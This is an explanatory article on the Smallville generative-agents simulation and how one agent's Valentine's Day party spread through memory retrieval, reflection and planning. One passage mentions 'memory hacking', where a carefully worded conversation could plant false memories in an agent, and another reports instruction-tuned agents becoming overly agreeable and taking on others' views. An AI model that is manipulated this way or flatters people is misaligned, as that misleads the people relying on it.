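# The Valentine's Day party in the Smallville generative-agents simulation

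## What was Smallville, and who lived in it?

Smallville is a small simulated town that researchers at Stanford University and Google built in 2023. It looks like a simple video game seen from above. Twenty-five characters live there, and a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) writes what each of them does and says. In one run, the character who owns the cafe held a Valentine's Day party and several others came, though the researchers had given the idea only to her.

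### Who built it, and what for

Joon Sung Park, then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, built the town with his Stanford colleagues Joseph O'Brien, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, and with Carrie Cai and Meredith Ringel Morris of Google Research. They released a preprint in April 2023 and presented the work that autumn at UIST, an academic conference on user interfaces.

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues set out to make believable characters, which in this field means characters that give an illusion of life. Such a character seems to make its own choices, as a character in a Disney film does, whether or not anything lies behind the appearance. The obvious use is in games, but a person could also rehearse a difficult conversation, such as a job interview, with a simulated partner. Someone planning an online forum could fill it with simulated users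 and watch how they behave before any real ones arrive, which the paper calls social prototyping. Five of the six authors had already tried this in 2022 with Social Simulacra, a system whose invented users wrote forum threads but had no memory.

Park cared less about games than about social science. In *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, he compared the project with Thomas Schelling's 1971 model. Schelling put dots on a grid, gave them a slight preference for neighbours of their own kind, and found that they ended up segregated. He had to leave out most of what people are like, but characters with jobs, friends and memories might let researchers include some of it.

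The Smallville experiment was not designed to test whether a group of programs can have a goal as a group. Park and his colleagues did look for group behaviour, and they report that news spread, that characters got to know one another and that some of them coordinated over the party. But Park told Stanford HAI that "We didn't design anything at a societal level". The individuals surprised him, but the group result did not, since believable individuals ought to add up to a believable crowd. Anyone who wants to distinguish a goal of the town from a goal of one inhabitant therefore has to use evidence collected for another purpose.

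### What a generative agent is

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that continues or answers a written prompt. Smallville ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of the model behind ChatGPT; access to the stronger GPT-4 was still by invitation. Given a description of a person, the time and the surroundings, such a model can usually suggest a plausible next action. Producing plausible behavior over several days is harder, because the model keeps no record of what it wrote for the same person an hour earlier, and a character's whole history soon becomes too long to include in every prompt.

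Park and colleagues populated Smallville with generative agents, which are simulated characters. A language model writes each agent's actions and speech using stored records of the agent's past. These records are kept in the memory stream, a time-stamped list in plain English of everything the agent has perceived, concluded or planned. Many entries are mundane, such as "The refrigerator is empty". Before each decision, a scoring step called retrieval selects the memories that seem relevant to the situation and adds them to the model's prompt.

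An agent's memory stream holds reflections and plans as well as what the agent has seen and heard. A reflection is a general conclusion that the language model draws from the agent's memories, such as that a student named Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research. The software stores it as a new memory. A plan is a schedule of places, times and actions, which the model outlines and then breaks into smaller steps. Without a plan, Klaus would go to lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one, because the model would choose his actions afresh at each moment.

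Verbs such as "decides", "remembers" and "invites" are shorthand here for text that a program produced in a character's name. Park and colleagues use them the same way and disclaim "genuine agency" in a footnote.

### The town

The researchers drew the map by hand. It has a cafe (Hobbs Cafe), a pub, a park, a college with a dormitory, a supply store, a combined market and pharmacy, and houses. Every home has a bed, a desk, a closet, a shelf, a bathroom and a kitchen.

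The software stores Smallville as a nested list, in which the world contains areas, areas contain rooms, and rooms contain objects. Each object has a state described in words, such as "on" for a stove or "occupied" for a bed. When a character uses an object, the software uses the language model to determine the object's new state. For example, the coffee machine at Hobbs Cafe goes from "off" to "brewing coffee" when the owner makes an espresso. At each step, the model also produces a sentence describing what a character is doing, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is writing in her journal". The software turns this sentence into a place on the map, a walking path and a few emojis over the character's head. Viewers can click on the character to read the full sentence.

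Each character knows only part of the map. It starts with familiar places (home, workplace, the usual shops), adds others as it walks into them, and doesn't learn of changes to a place until it returns. Its knowledge of other characters is also incomplete and can be outdated, because the server sends it information only about what is within a fixed visual range. News in Smallville could therefore pass only between characters who had come close enough to notice one another and then started talking.

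The language model receives its surroundings as text, so the characters' behavior depends heavily on the wording. The dormitory bathroom is for one person, but characters walked in while it was occupied, presumably because the model had learned from text in which dormitory bathrooms hold several people at once. Park and colleagues suggest that a better label, such as "one-person bathroom", would probably fix this. A few characters also went into shops after they closed at five o'clock.

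### The inhabitants

The researchers wrote one paragraph to start each of the 25 characters. John Lin's, which is printed in the paper, describes a shopkeeper at the Willows Market and Pharmacy who loves to help people and is always looking for ways to make it easier for customers to get their medicine. He lives with his wife Mei, a college professor, and their son Eddy, who studies music theory. He has known the old couple next door, Sam and Jennifer Moore, for a few years and thinks Sam is a kind man. He knows one neighbour well and has heard of two others he hasn't met. He and Tom Moreno, his colleague and friend, like to discuss local politics.

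Semicolons divide this paragraph into ten phrases, and the software enters each one into John's memory stream as a separate memory before the simulation starts. A fact, intention or relationship that the designers put into an agent's memory this way is a seed. Nine of John's ten phrases concern his family, neighbours or colleagues, so he starts with a social circle as well as a job. As the stream fills with new records, the short summary of John that goes into his prompts is based on them as well as the seeds.

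The morning that the paper traces shows what the system generates from such a paragraph. John gets up at seven, brushes his teeth, showers, eats breakfast and checks the news. At eight Eddy hurries out of his room and tells his father about a piece of music he has to finish for a class that week. After Eddy leaves, Mei gets up and asks whether he has gone to school. John says that he has, and tells her about the music. By nine John is behind his counter. The language model supplied the breakfast and the opening time, which are not in his paragraph. John could tell Mei about the composition because his conversation with Eddy was by then in his memory stream, and news of the party spread through the town in a similar way.

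Sam Moore is running for mayor, though in one conversation Tom Moreno expresses a low opinion of him. Abigail Chen is a 25-year-old animator, and Rajiv Patel is a painter. The college students include Klaus Mueller, who is writing a paper on gentrification, and Maria Lopez, who is described as having a secret crush on him. Isabella Rodriguez runs Hobbs Cafe, and Maria is a regular customer and a close friend of hers.

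### How a user can intervene

Users can talk to any character in ordinary English after specifying what role they are playing. When a user posing as a news reporter asked John who was running for office, John named Sam. Users can also enter the town, either by taking over an existing character or by arriving as a stranger, and the inhabitants treat them like any other character. Users can change the state of objects too, and the characters respond. If a user changes Isabella's stove from "turned on" to "burning", she turns it off and starts her breakfast again.

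Users can control a character most directly through what Park and colleagues call the "inner voice". The user speaks to the character as its own thought, which makes the language model more likely to treat the words as an order. When a user told John through his inner voice that he was going to run against Sam, he decided to become a candidate and told his wife and son.

Like a seed memory, the inner voice gives one character an intention and leaves the rest to the simulation, but a user delivers it during the run. Isabella's party was already in her memories when the run began, and Park and colleagues report that word of it then spread without user intervention.

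### Two days, and what they cost

The run that produced the party covered two full days of game time. "Generative Agents: Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior" reports that it took several real days and cost thousands of dollars in fees for the language model, whose provider charges by the token (a word or a piece of one). The run was expensive because every plan, line of dialogue and choice of a room to walk to needs at least one call to the model, for 25 characters who take their turns one after another.

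The paper is not quite consistent about how long the simulation took to run. An appendix gives the system's speed as roughly one game minute per real second, at which two game days would take 48 minutes, but the passage on the study's limitations gives a figure of several days. Perhaps the appendix describes a nominal speed, and waiting times and interruptions made the real run far slower. The figure of several days is the safer of the two.

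Jeong (2024), in *Reimagining Generative Agents*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, calls the cost of running the simulation prohibitive and looks for a way to reduce it. Jeong rebuilt the architecture in a three-dimensional setting with a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, then stored the model's answers and reused them when a new prompt closely resembled an earlier one. This cut the cost of a six-hour simulation by 80.3 per cent. The reused answers fitted simple prompts well, but the method worked poorly for prompts with a lot of background about a character, which is a drawback in a town whose interest lies in what its characters remember about each other.

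### What a game would have needed instead

Characters in commercial games mostly follow rules that a programmer wrote in advance. One common technique, the finite-state machine, lists the states a character can be in, such as asleep, working or fighting, and what triggers each change of state. Another, the behaviour tree, is a branching series of checks. In Jeong's example, a character in a role-playing game runs through these checks to decide whether to fight, flee or talk to the player. Both methods are predictable and need little computing power, and they can manage simple social behaviour in games such as The Sims, but they fail in situations that nobody foresaw.

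Another approach was to let the characters learn from reward. Programs trained this way have played StarCraft and Dota 2 at a superhuman level, but unlike those games, everyday life in a small town has no winners or score to maximise. According to Park, researchers had given up on believable characters as too difficult about ten years before language models made the problem look approachable again.

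To stage a party in a scripted game, a developer would have to decide for each guest when they hear about it, whether they come, when and by what route they arrive, and what they say on the way in. With tens of characters, the developer would need tens of scripts and would have to go through them again whenever the party changed. Park and colleagues claim that in Smallville it was enough to tell one character that she wanted to throw a party. This claim covers only the work of designing the event itself, since people had already made the map, the 25 paragraphs and the software that builds the prompts.

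### The party

Isabella Rodriguez began the simulation intending to hold a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February. She invited people as she met them and decorated the cafe the day before with Maria's help. Maria asked Klaus to come with her. By the end of the two-day simulation, twelve characters besides Isabella had heard of the party, and five came.

It is not obvious how an intention in one character's memory reached twelve others, or how much of the evening was already in the paragraphs the researchers had written. The figures come from a single, expensive run, so another run might have ended with a full cafe or with Isabella alone. It is also unclear whether the party was in any sense a goal of the town, or only Isabella's. Park and colleagues wanted believable characters, so they had no need to ask this.

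## How did one agent's intention reach the others?

For Klaus Mueller to walk into Hobbs Cafe at five o'clock on 14 February, Isabella had to mention the party to him, drawing on an entry in her memory stream, and he had to remember what she said and include it in his plan for the day. The language model wrote the text at every stage. Ordinary program code did everything else, including choosing what went into each prompt, reading and filing the reply, and moving the figures across the map. The invitation could get lost in either the model or this code, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The book defines an agent of this kind as the model and the harness together.

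Klaus told the researchers after the run that Isabella had invited him. Park and colleagues do not print the conversation in which she invited him or the prompts behind it, but they print the prompts for an exchange between John Lin and his son Eddy. All 25 agents share one architecture, so Isabella's prompts must have had the same form.

### Isabella's plan for the day

Many prompts open with a paragraph that describes the agent. The software builds it from the agent's name, age and traits, and from three searches of the memory stream for the agent's core characteristics, its current daily occupation, and its feelings about its recent progress in life. The model condenses the results of each search, and the software reuses the paragraph until the next regular update. A fact in this paragraph can therefore affect almost everything the agent does. Isabella's paragraph very probably included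 her intention to hold a party, because she kept raising the subject with people she met.

To plan a day, the software gives the model this paragraph, a summary of the day before, the date, and the start of a numbered list of the agent's plans "in broad strokes". The model completes the list with five to eight blocks. Eddy's list had classes from ten, work on his composition from one to five, dinner at half past five and bed by eleven. The software stores the list in the memory stream, then has the model divide each block into hours and the hours into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. Eddy's afternoon of composing included a snack at 4:00, a short walk at 4:05 and some tidying at 4:50. The software makes the finest divisions only shortly before each stretch begins, because the day has often departed from the original list by then.

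In a tutorial on the system, *Hands-on LLM-based Agents* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows what such a prompt might look like for Isabella on 14 February. The prompt includes a note that it is the day of the party and that she is excited, and the model's list has her going over the last details at seven and opening the cafe at eight. This is a teaching example, not a log of the original run, but it illustrates how directly the descriptive paragraph can shape the plan. If the paragraph hadn't mentioned the party, the model would probably have planned an ordinary day behind the counter.

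A plan entry such as "decorate the cafe" has a place, a starting time and a duration, but no list of people to invite. The guest list therefore depended on whom Isabella happened to meet.

### Someone comes into view

In one of his printed plans, Klaus eats lunch at Hobbs Cafe at noon with a book. Suppose he does this on 13 February. Once he is within Isabella's visual range, the server adds a line about what he is doing to her memory stream. It also adds lines about the tables and the coffee machine, and she does not react to most of these. A painter standing at an easel will record it repeatedly without having any reason to respond.

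When an agent perceives something, the software therefore has the model decide whether the agent should continue its plan or react. The prompt contains the descriptive paragraph, the date and time, what the agent is doing, the observation and a short summary of relevant memories. It ends with the question of whether the agent should react and, if so, how. In the printed example, John has come home early and sees Eddy taking a walk at 4:56 p.m. The model's output is that John could ask Eddy about the music composition.

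The summary of relevant memories comes from two searches. The first query is a question about how the observer and the observed person are related, and the second is a statement of what that person is doing. For Isabella and Klaus, these would be something like "What is Isabella's relationship with Klaus?" and "Klaus is reading". Neither query mentions a party. The party can enter the prompt through the paragraph about Isabella, the note of what she is doing at that moment, or a memory of Klaus that involves it. Without any of these, she would most likely greet him, ask about his book and not invite him.

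The model may also return no reaction, in which case Klaus eats his lunch and leaves. If it returns one, the software has the model rewrite the plan from that moment on. If the reaction involves another agent, a conversation begins.

### How the software picks memories

All of these prompts depend on retrieval. Even if an agent's whole stream fitted into a prompt, the irrelevant entries could distract the model. Condensing the stream works badly too. When Park and colleagues tried it and asked Isabella what she was passionate about, she gave a bland answer about collaboration and a clean, well-organised cafe. When the software retrieved selected memories instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events such as the Valentine's Day party.

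The software scores every memory in the stream by adding up its recency, importance and relevance. It then gives the language model the highest-scoring memories that fit in the prompt.

A memory's recency is 1 when the software has just used it, and is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour after that. At that rate, an unused memory would take almost six days to lose half its recency, and the whole run lasted two. Recency is measured from the last retrieval rather than from the event itself, so talking about something makes the memory fresh again. Isabella's party kept coming up, so her memories of it can hardly have lost much recency.

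The model rates each memory's importance once, when the software creates the memory, using a whole number from 1 to 10. In the prompt, 1 means purely mundane, like brushing teeth, and 10 means extremely poignant, like a break-up or a college acceptance. Cleaning up a room received a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8.

Relevance measures how close a memory is in meaning to the query. To calculate it, the software uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model computes from pieces of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them when each is pictured as an arrow. It multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the products and divides the total by the lengths of both arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1 and arrows at right angles score 0. For example, with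 only two numbers in each list, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

A rating of 8 would swamp a similarity of 0.85 if the software simply added them. It therefore rescales each component across the memories it is comparing, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

rescaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Then it adds the rescaled components with equal weight:

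score = recency + importance + relevance

In this invented example, Maria asks Klaus at ten in the evening on 13 February what he is doing the next day. The software searches his memory stream with a query about his plans for 14 February. The three candidate memories are Isabella's invitation from lunchtime, some reading he did after dinner, and an observation that a desk was idle. In the table, each arrow points from the original value to the rescaled one.

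| Memory | Hours since last use | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella's invitation | 10 | 0.951 → 0 | 8 → 1 | 0.85 → 1 | 2.00 |
| Reading | 2 | 0.990 → 0.887 | 3 → 0.286 | 0.70 → 0.400 | 1.57 |
| Idle desk | 1 | 0.995 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0.60 → 0 | 1.00 |

The invitation scores highest although it is the oldest of the three memories. Its margin would be larger if rescaling did not exaggerate the effect of age. The recency scores of the desk and the invitation differ by only 0.044 before rescaling but by 1 afterwards, as much as the rescaled importance scores of the most and least important memories.

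The rescaled values also depend on what else is in the stream. Suppose there were a fourth memory that was last used 20 hours ago and otherwise has the same scores as the desk memory. The invitation would no longer be the least recently used, so its recency would rise from 0 to 0.51 and its total to 2.51. Real streams contain many old and trivial entries, so age would usually lower the score of a same-day invitation less than this small example suggests.

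A single rating by the model can matter more. Had the model rated the invitation a 3 instead of an 8, the reading would have tied with it on importance and beaten it in total score, 2.29 to 2.00. The three memories here are short enough to all fit into a prompt, so their order would make no difference. In a full stream, though, a memory that ranks too low never reaches the model.

Agents sometimes failed to retrieve what they had heard. Rajiv Patel had heard that Sam was running for mayor, but when the researchers asked him about the election, he replied that he hadn't been following it closely. Tom Moreno wasn't sure there was a Valentine's Day party, yet he remembered that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella "at the party, if one is happening". The software had retrieved his memory of what they planned to talk about there, but not his memory of hearing about the party.

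### Do the published rule and the released program agree?

Anyone who reruns Smallville starts from the program that Park and colleagues released, so a difference between it and the formula in their paper would matter. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on memory systems for scientific work, the released program also sets all three weights to 1. This is weak evidence about the code, because it is a passing remark in a summary of earlier systems and repeats the value in the original paper.

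The rescaling step has somewhat better support. Mesa-LLM is a software library for simulations of this kind, and a comment in its *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory* describes the library's rescaling function as a mirror of the one in the released program. If all memories have the same importance, the highest and lowest values are equal and the formula would divide by zero, so the function gives every memory 0.5.

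Mesa-LLM has not yet added relevance, so it ranks memories only by recency and importance. Under that rule, Klaus's reading would score 1.17 and the invitation 1.00. In the example, the invitation ranks higher only because the relevance score compares meanings.

*Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a study of programs that write code, uses different weights (0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance) and describes its version as an adaptation, not a replication. With those weights, the invitation scores 5.00 and the reading 2.21. If relevance and importance keep a weight of 1, the reading would score higher only if recency had a weight above about 1.5. The result in this example therefore does not depend on the exact weights, though it could if the memories' scores were closer.

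### The invitation becomes a memory

Once Isabella has a reason to speak, the software prompts the model for her first line. The prompt includes the material that led to her reaction, what she intends to do, and a question about what she would say. Klaus may or may not react to being spoken to, as with any other event. The software searches his stream for memories of Isabella and anything related to her last remark. If the model has him answer, the model writes his line from those memories and the conversation so far. The two take turns until the model has one of them end the conversation.

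Klaus hears of the party only if one of these lines mentions it, and he hears whatever version the line contains. The agents rarely made up whole events, but they did add details. Isabella, who knew that Sam was a candidate, told an interviewer that he was going to make an announcement the next day, though the two had never discussed one. The architecture does not compare a remark with the memory entry it came from, so a wrong starting time for the party could have passed from agent to agent.

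Klaus's memory stream stores what he has heard, and the model rates its importance. An invitation seems more important than a chat about the weather, and a high rating would make him more likely to retrieve it later. Hu and colleagues divide the entries in the stream into events, chats and thoughts, and they show how the model condenses a chat into a thought. In their example, Isabella and a guest named Francisco Lopez talk about the preparations. The resulting sentence records that the two are excited about the Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe and are working on his performance. It doesn't include the day or hour, so a guest who retrieved only a sentence like this would not know when to come.

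The software also has no way of checking whether a party exists, so an invitation to an imaginary one would have gone into an agent's memory stream just as Isabella's did. Park and colleagues warn of what they call memory hacking, in which a carefully worded conversation could convince an agent that something had happened when it hadn't.

Klaus could then pass the invitation on. When he next met someone, a search of his memory stream might return the invitation, and the model might have him mention it. The architecture has no separate procedure for spreading news. An agent can repeat an invitation in any ordinary conversation if that memory ranks high enough to enter the prompt.

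### Where reflection could matter

Memories of single events are a poor basis for judging people. When Park and colleagues asked Klaus to choose one acquaintance to spend an hour with, using only his observations, he picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he met often but only in passing. When he could also use his reflections, he picked Maria, because he had concluded that he and Maria shared an interest in research.

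The software starts a round of reflection when the importance scores of an agent's latest events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. An invitation rated 8 contributes about 5% of that total. The model receives the agent's 100 most recent entries and generates three general questions that they could answer, such as what topic Klaus is passionate about. The software uses each question as a query to retrieve relevant memories. The model then draws five conclusions from these memories and cites by number the entries that support each one. The software stores the conclusions with pointers to those entries. Later rounds can build on them, so an observation about a library book may help support a broad statement about Klaus's character.

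Reflection could have affected the party through relationships. When Maria asked Klaus to go with her, the software searched his stream for memories of her, and a stored conclusion that they had much in common would have made a warm reply more likely. Isabella might also have asked Maria for help decorating because of a conclusion about their friendship, though Maria's seeds already described the two as close friends.

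News of the party could spread without reflection. An agent could repeat "There is a party at Hobbs Cafe at five on the 14th" or put it in a plan without drawing a general conclusion. The tests that removed reflection compared agents' answers to interview questions, so they do not show how much reflection contributed to attendance.

Reflection might even have kept some guests away. If an agent's conclusions are all about work, the paragraph that describes the agent will be about work too, and the next day's plan is based on that paragraph. This is a guess, but it fits Rajiv, who said he was too busy preparing a show of his paintings to make plans for Valentine's Day.

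### From a promise to a plan

On 13 February Klaus can agree to come to the party, but the software then rewrites only the rest of that day's plan. Park and colleagues describe no diary in which an agent could enter an appointment for the following day. The model drafts each day's plan from the paragraph about the agent and a summary of the previous day, and the prompt they print has no separate place for appointments. One of those two texts therefore had to mention the invitation for it to reach the plan for the 14th. If the summary covered Klaus's lectures, lunch and reading but left out a brief conversation in the cafe, the model would have written a sensible plan that didn't include the party.

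Seven agents heard about the party but did not come. When the researchers interviewed them, three, including Rajiv, named something else they had to do. The other four expressed interest but had made no plan to come. This suggests that the invitation was still in their memory streams, where a direct question about the party could retrieve it, but had not reached the prompt for the day's plan. However, the researchers do not print these four agents' plans, and the agents may have expressed interest only because a language model tends to answer a friendly question about a party that way, whatever the agent had intended to do.

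Agents' answers about their plans are an unreliable guide to what they do. In one interview, Klaus said he would be working in the library at six in the evening "today", but he was one of the five agents who came to the party, which ran from five to seven. The question may have referred to another day, or the model may have described a typical evening for him.

A plan that included the party could still change, because the software replaces the rest of the day's plan every time an agent reacts to something. A guest who stopped to chat at half past four could have come away with a new plan for the evening, which might or might not include the party, depending on what the model generated from the prompt. The researchers suggest that a better design would change only the parts of the plan that need it.

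### Getting to the cafe

A plan entry is text, so the software must turn it into a destination. It gives the model the paragraph about the agent, the agent's current location with its rooms, the other areas the agent knows, and a description of the planned action. The prompt also includes an instruction to prefer the current area if the agent can do the activity there. The model returns the name of one area. The software then prompts the model again for a room in that area, and then for an object in that room, to get a precise spot on the map.

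The wording of an agent's plan affects where the agent goes. An agent that plans to "attend the Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe" is unlikely to go elsewhere, because the plan names the location. If Klaus's plan is only to "celebrate Valentine's Day with Maria", he could go to the cafe, go to the pub or stay in his dormitory, since agents are instructed to prefer the area they are already in. An agent also has to know about the cafe to choose it, but many agents went there for lunch from the start.

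The agents chose less typical places as the run went on. Some agents who had been eating lunch at the cafe discovered the pub and began going there at midday instead, though the researchers had meant it for the evening. Each new place an agent discovered lengthened the list in its prompt and gave the model another place it could wrongly choose.

Isabella also had to be at the party. She works at the cafe and had arranged the event, so her plan was likely to keep her there, but no rule required her to stay. When Klaus and Maria walked in at five, they came within visual range of her and the other guests, and the cycle of observation, reaction and conversation began again. The server records only each agent's location, current action and object in use, so the party existed only in the agents' memories and plans and in what they were doing in the same room at the same time.

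### Many chances to hear, one chance to come

The first half of this chain could succeed despite missed opportunities. If Isabella failed to mention the party to a customer at noon, she could do so at four, and somebody else might mention it in the meantime. Agents met often, and over the two days the proportion of pairs who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 of the 300 possible pairs to 222. Park and colleagues searched the memory stream of every agent who claimed to know about the party for the conversation in which it had heard the news, and they found one each time.

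To attend, an invited agent had to recall the invitation on the right morning, put the party in its plan, keep it there through any changes and go to the right building, all before seven in the evening. Failing at any one step meant missing the party. If each of the four steps worked 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would work about 41 per cent of the time, close to the 42 per cent of guests (five of twelve) who came. The match looks better than it is because the 80 per cent figure was chosen for the example, but the calculation shows that more than half the guests can miss the party without any one step being especially unreliable.

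The interviews nevertheless suggest that planning was the weakest step. All seven absentees had something else to do or had not planned to come, and the researchers mention no agent who set out for the party but ended up in the wrong place.

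## How much of the outcome was supplied in advance?

Park and colleagues give two counts of what they specified in advance to produce the party. In the abstract, they count "only a single user-specified notion", which is one agent's wish to hold the party. Later they write that the user set two things, Isabella's intention to throw the party and Maria's crush on Klaus.

The later count of what was supplied in advance is more accurate. The abstract lists dates to the party among the results of a single notion, and the introduction also traces a date back to one seed. But the only date the paper describes is Maria's with Klaus, and Maria's starting description already included her crush on him.

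Even two is a low count, because it includes only what a user would add to an existing town. A game developer might reasonably count this way, since the same town can be reused for other events. The researchers ran a second story in it, Sam's campaign for mayor. But the party also depended on what was already in the town. If John Lin's ten phrases are typical, the 25 inhabitants started with about 250 seed phrases in total, and many of these specified who knew whom.

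The table separates what the designers wrote from what the language model had learned in training and what depended on the run.

| Part of the story | Designers | Language model | The run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The party | Isabella's intention, the date, the hours and the cafe | What people do to prepare for a party | Maria's arrival at the cafe in time to help decorate |
| The invitations | Possibly an instruction to invite people | The words of each invitation | Whom Isabella met |
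| Maria's date | Her crush on Klaus | The idea that a crush is a reason to ask someone out | Their conversation on the evening of the 13th |
| The attendance | Friendships and daily habits | A tendency to accept | Which twelve heard and which five came |

### The wording of Isabella's seed

Isabella did not have to choose a day, a time or a place. Her seed gave the date and the hours, and Park and colleagues treat the party "at Hobbs Cafe" as something she knew from the start. Five guests arrived at five o'clock, the hour the researchers had written down, so the guests did not have to agree on a time either. The agents still had to pass the hour on correctly in conversation and plan around it, but that is easier than settling on a time together.

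It is less clear whether the seed also described Isabella as inviting people. Park and colleagues print John Lin's starting paragraph but not hers, and they describe her seed only as an intent to plan the party. If the seed contained nothing more, the language model generated the idea of inviting guests rather than continuing something the seed already described.

The nearest evidence comes from a team at Tencent who ran the Smallville software to make it cheaper. Their paper, *Affordable Generative Agents* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), states in one place that Isabella plans to host the party and invite as many people as possible, and in another that she was "pre-set to host" it and invites as many people as possible. The first sentence makes the inviting part of her plan, while the second could describe what she did during the run. Both are paraphrases, so they do not establish what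 was in the seed.

Scientific American's *Can a Generative AI Agent Accurately Mimic My Personality* says that Isabella "spontaneously" began handing out invitations. If Isabella had been instructed to invite people, that would undercut this claim, but it would not explain what the other agents did. Only Isabella knew about the party at the start, so Maria could not have asked Klaus to it until someone had told her. Even an instruction to invite everyone would not have determined whom Isabella met.

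A later re-run shows how closely an agent's plan for the day can follow the text about her. *Infected Smallville* (2025) examines how the threat of disease affects the agents' social lives. In it, Isabella's status for 14 February mentions the party at Hobbs Cafe at five, her worry about swine flu and a meeting with Maria to decide whether to go ahead. Her plan for the day puts the meeting at three, with the preparations and the party to follow only if the two of them think it is safe. Nearly everything unusual in the plan was already in the status. However, this status text comes from the day of the party, so it doesn't show how the original seed was worded.

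### A sociable host in a busy cafe

The designers gave the intention to hold a party to Isabella, who was well placed to announce it. In the character description that Hu and colleagues reproduce in their tutorial, she is 34, "friendly, outgoing, hospitable", and loves to make people feel welcome. She also runs the cafe where many of the agents ate lunch. A shy night worker with the same intention would have had fewer people to tell, and the model might have been less likely to write an invitation for her.

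Isabella may not have been unusually friendly for Smallville. In one of the prompts that Park and colleagues print, Eddy Lin, a 19-year-old music student, has the same three traits as Isabella, in the same order. Two characters are too few to judge the whole town by, but if the designers used this description widely, they also gave her a receptive audience.

Some of the meetings were also built into the characters' habits. The Smallville software comes with a smaller town of three characters, Isabella, Maria and Klaus. Yu and colleagues report that its designers gave Maria and Klaus a routine of eating lunch at Hobbs Cafe. The two students meet there, talk about their studies and run into Isabella, who invites them to the party. Nobody wrote their conversation, but the routine made it very likely. The full town had more people and places, so fewer of its meetings can have been this predictable.

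Sam's campaign offers a rough comparison. It also started with one agent who knew about it, and by the end of the two days seven others had heard, against twelve for the party. The difference may come from Isabella's job or from the content of the news, since a host has to tell people about a party, whereas a candidate's neighbours don't have to discuss his campaign. We can't separate these explanations with one run and two pieces of news.

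Yu and colleagues also looked at how far the agents depart from their descriptions by running the three-character town repeatedly and counting the different types of activity. After many runs the agents stopped producing new types, and what they did matched their written profiles closely. The model's randomness mostly changed the wording of an activity and rarely the activity itself. When the researchers added randomly chosen memories to the prompts, the agents did a wider range of things. For example, after a memory that a toilet was idle was added, Isabella decided to clean it before her guests arrived.

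This is fairly good evidence that the profiles limit what the agents do, though it covers only three characters and their activities, not who talks to whom. A limited repertoire also suits the team's cost-saving method of storing and reusing the agents' actions.

Changing part of an agent's profile can be enough to change a simulation's result. In *Challenge of Realistic Personas in Social Network Simulations*, researchers removed parts of the political identity they had given to agents on a simulated social network. After some of these cuts, the agents began to form ties across party lines, even though they kept their party labels. Their descriptions were full of political conflict, unlike those in Smallville, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the 25 paragraphs describing Smallville's agents were neutral background.

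### Friendships that came with the town

At the start, roughly 50 pairs of agents knew of each other, so each agent had an average of four such acquaintances. Some agents' descriptions list many more people, such as John Lin's, which lists nine, though some of them may not have known him.

The designers wrote Maria's friendship with Isabella in advance. It made Maria a natural person to ask for help with the decorations, and her crush on Klaus gave her a reason to bring him. Two of the five guests therefore came from a small group whose relationships were partly in place at the start. But the crush may have made little difference to attendance. Isabella had invited Klaus herself, and Maria had helped prepare the party, so each had another reason to come.

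Most ties formed during the run, which brought the average to nearly 18 acquaintances per agent. The designers wrote fewer than a quarter of the final ties, but those may have mattered most early on, when few agents had heard of the party and each conversation with a friend could add another agent to pass on the news.

Park told Stanford HAI that the team had designed nothing at the level of society. This is true in that no seed describes the whole town or tells the inhabitants to act together. However, the 50 acquaintances that the designers entered, one character at a time, make a social network.

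### What the model already knew about parties

Isabella gathered materials and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating the cafe. Unless her seed mentioned these preparations, they came from the language model, which had learned from its training text what people usually do before a party. Klaus did not need an explanation of Valentine's Day either, because the model could connect a crush, a party on 14 February and an invitation, which often appear together in stories and accounts of real life.

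Park and colleagues rely on this knowledge. They argue that language models encode a wide range of human behaviour and can produce it when the prompt describes a specific enough situation. The designers therefore did no work on the decorating, but the knowledge behind it was in the language model before the simulation began.

The model's general knowledge sometimes got into the town by mistake. Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who had written *Wealth of Nations*. She had not heard this from anyone in Smallville. It came from the model's information about the eighteenth-century economist of the same name.

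That error is easy to spot because it is absurd. When the model fills in something sensible, such as putting up decorations before a party, it looks like the character's decision. A party for an invented holiday would make the difference easier to see. If the designers described the holiday's customs to only one agent, the others could learn them only through conversation, so any custom they all followed would have had to spread that way. With Valentine's Day, 25 agents can behave alike without talking to each other because the same model writes all of them.

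### A host who rarely said no

Park and colleagues also suspect that instruction tuning made the inhabitants too polite and too cooperative. Instruction tuning is a further round of training that companies usually give chat models to teach them to follow instructions and answer helpfully. Mei Lin, for example, often greeted her own husband formally, asked politely about his day and ended the conversation by telling him that it had been good talking to him as always.

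As a host, Isabella rarely refused other agents' suggestions. They suggested that she add a Shakespeare reading to the party or turn it into a professional networking event, though neither suited her character. Over time, the interests she described became more like those of the people she talked to. When the researchers asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it and had been looking for ways to promote creativity and innovation in her community.

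Something similar may have happened to Klaus, who starts out as a sociology student writing a paper on gentrification. In an interview after the run, he said he was fascinated by the intersection of local politics, the development of medicines and mathematical patterns in nature. John Lin sells medicines, and several agents had been discussing the election. Park and colleagues do not discuss this answer, but Klaus seems to have picked up interests from other agents.

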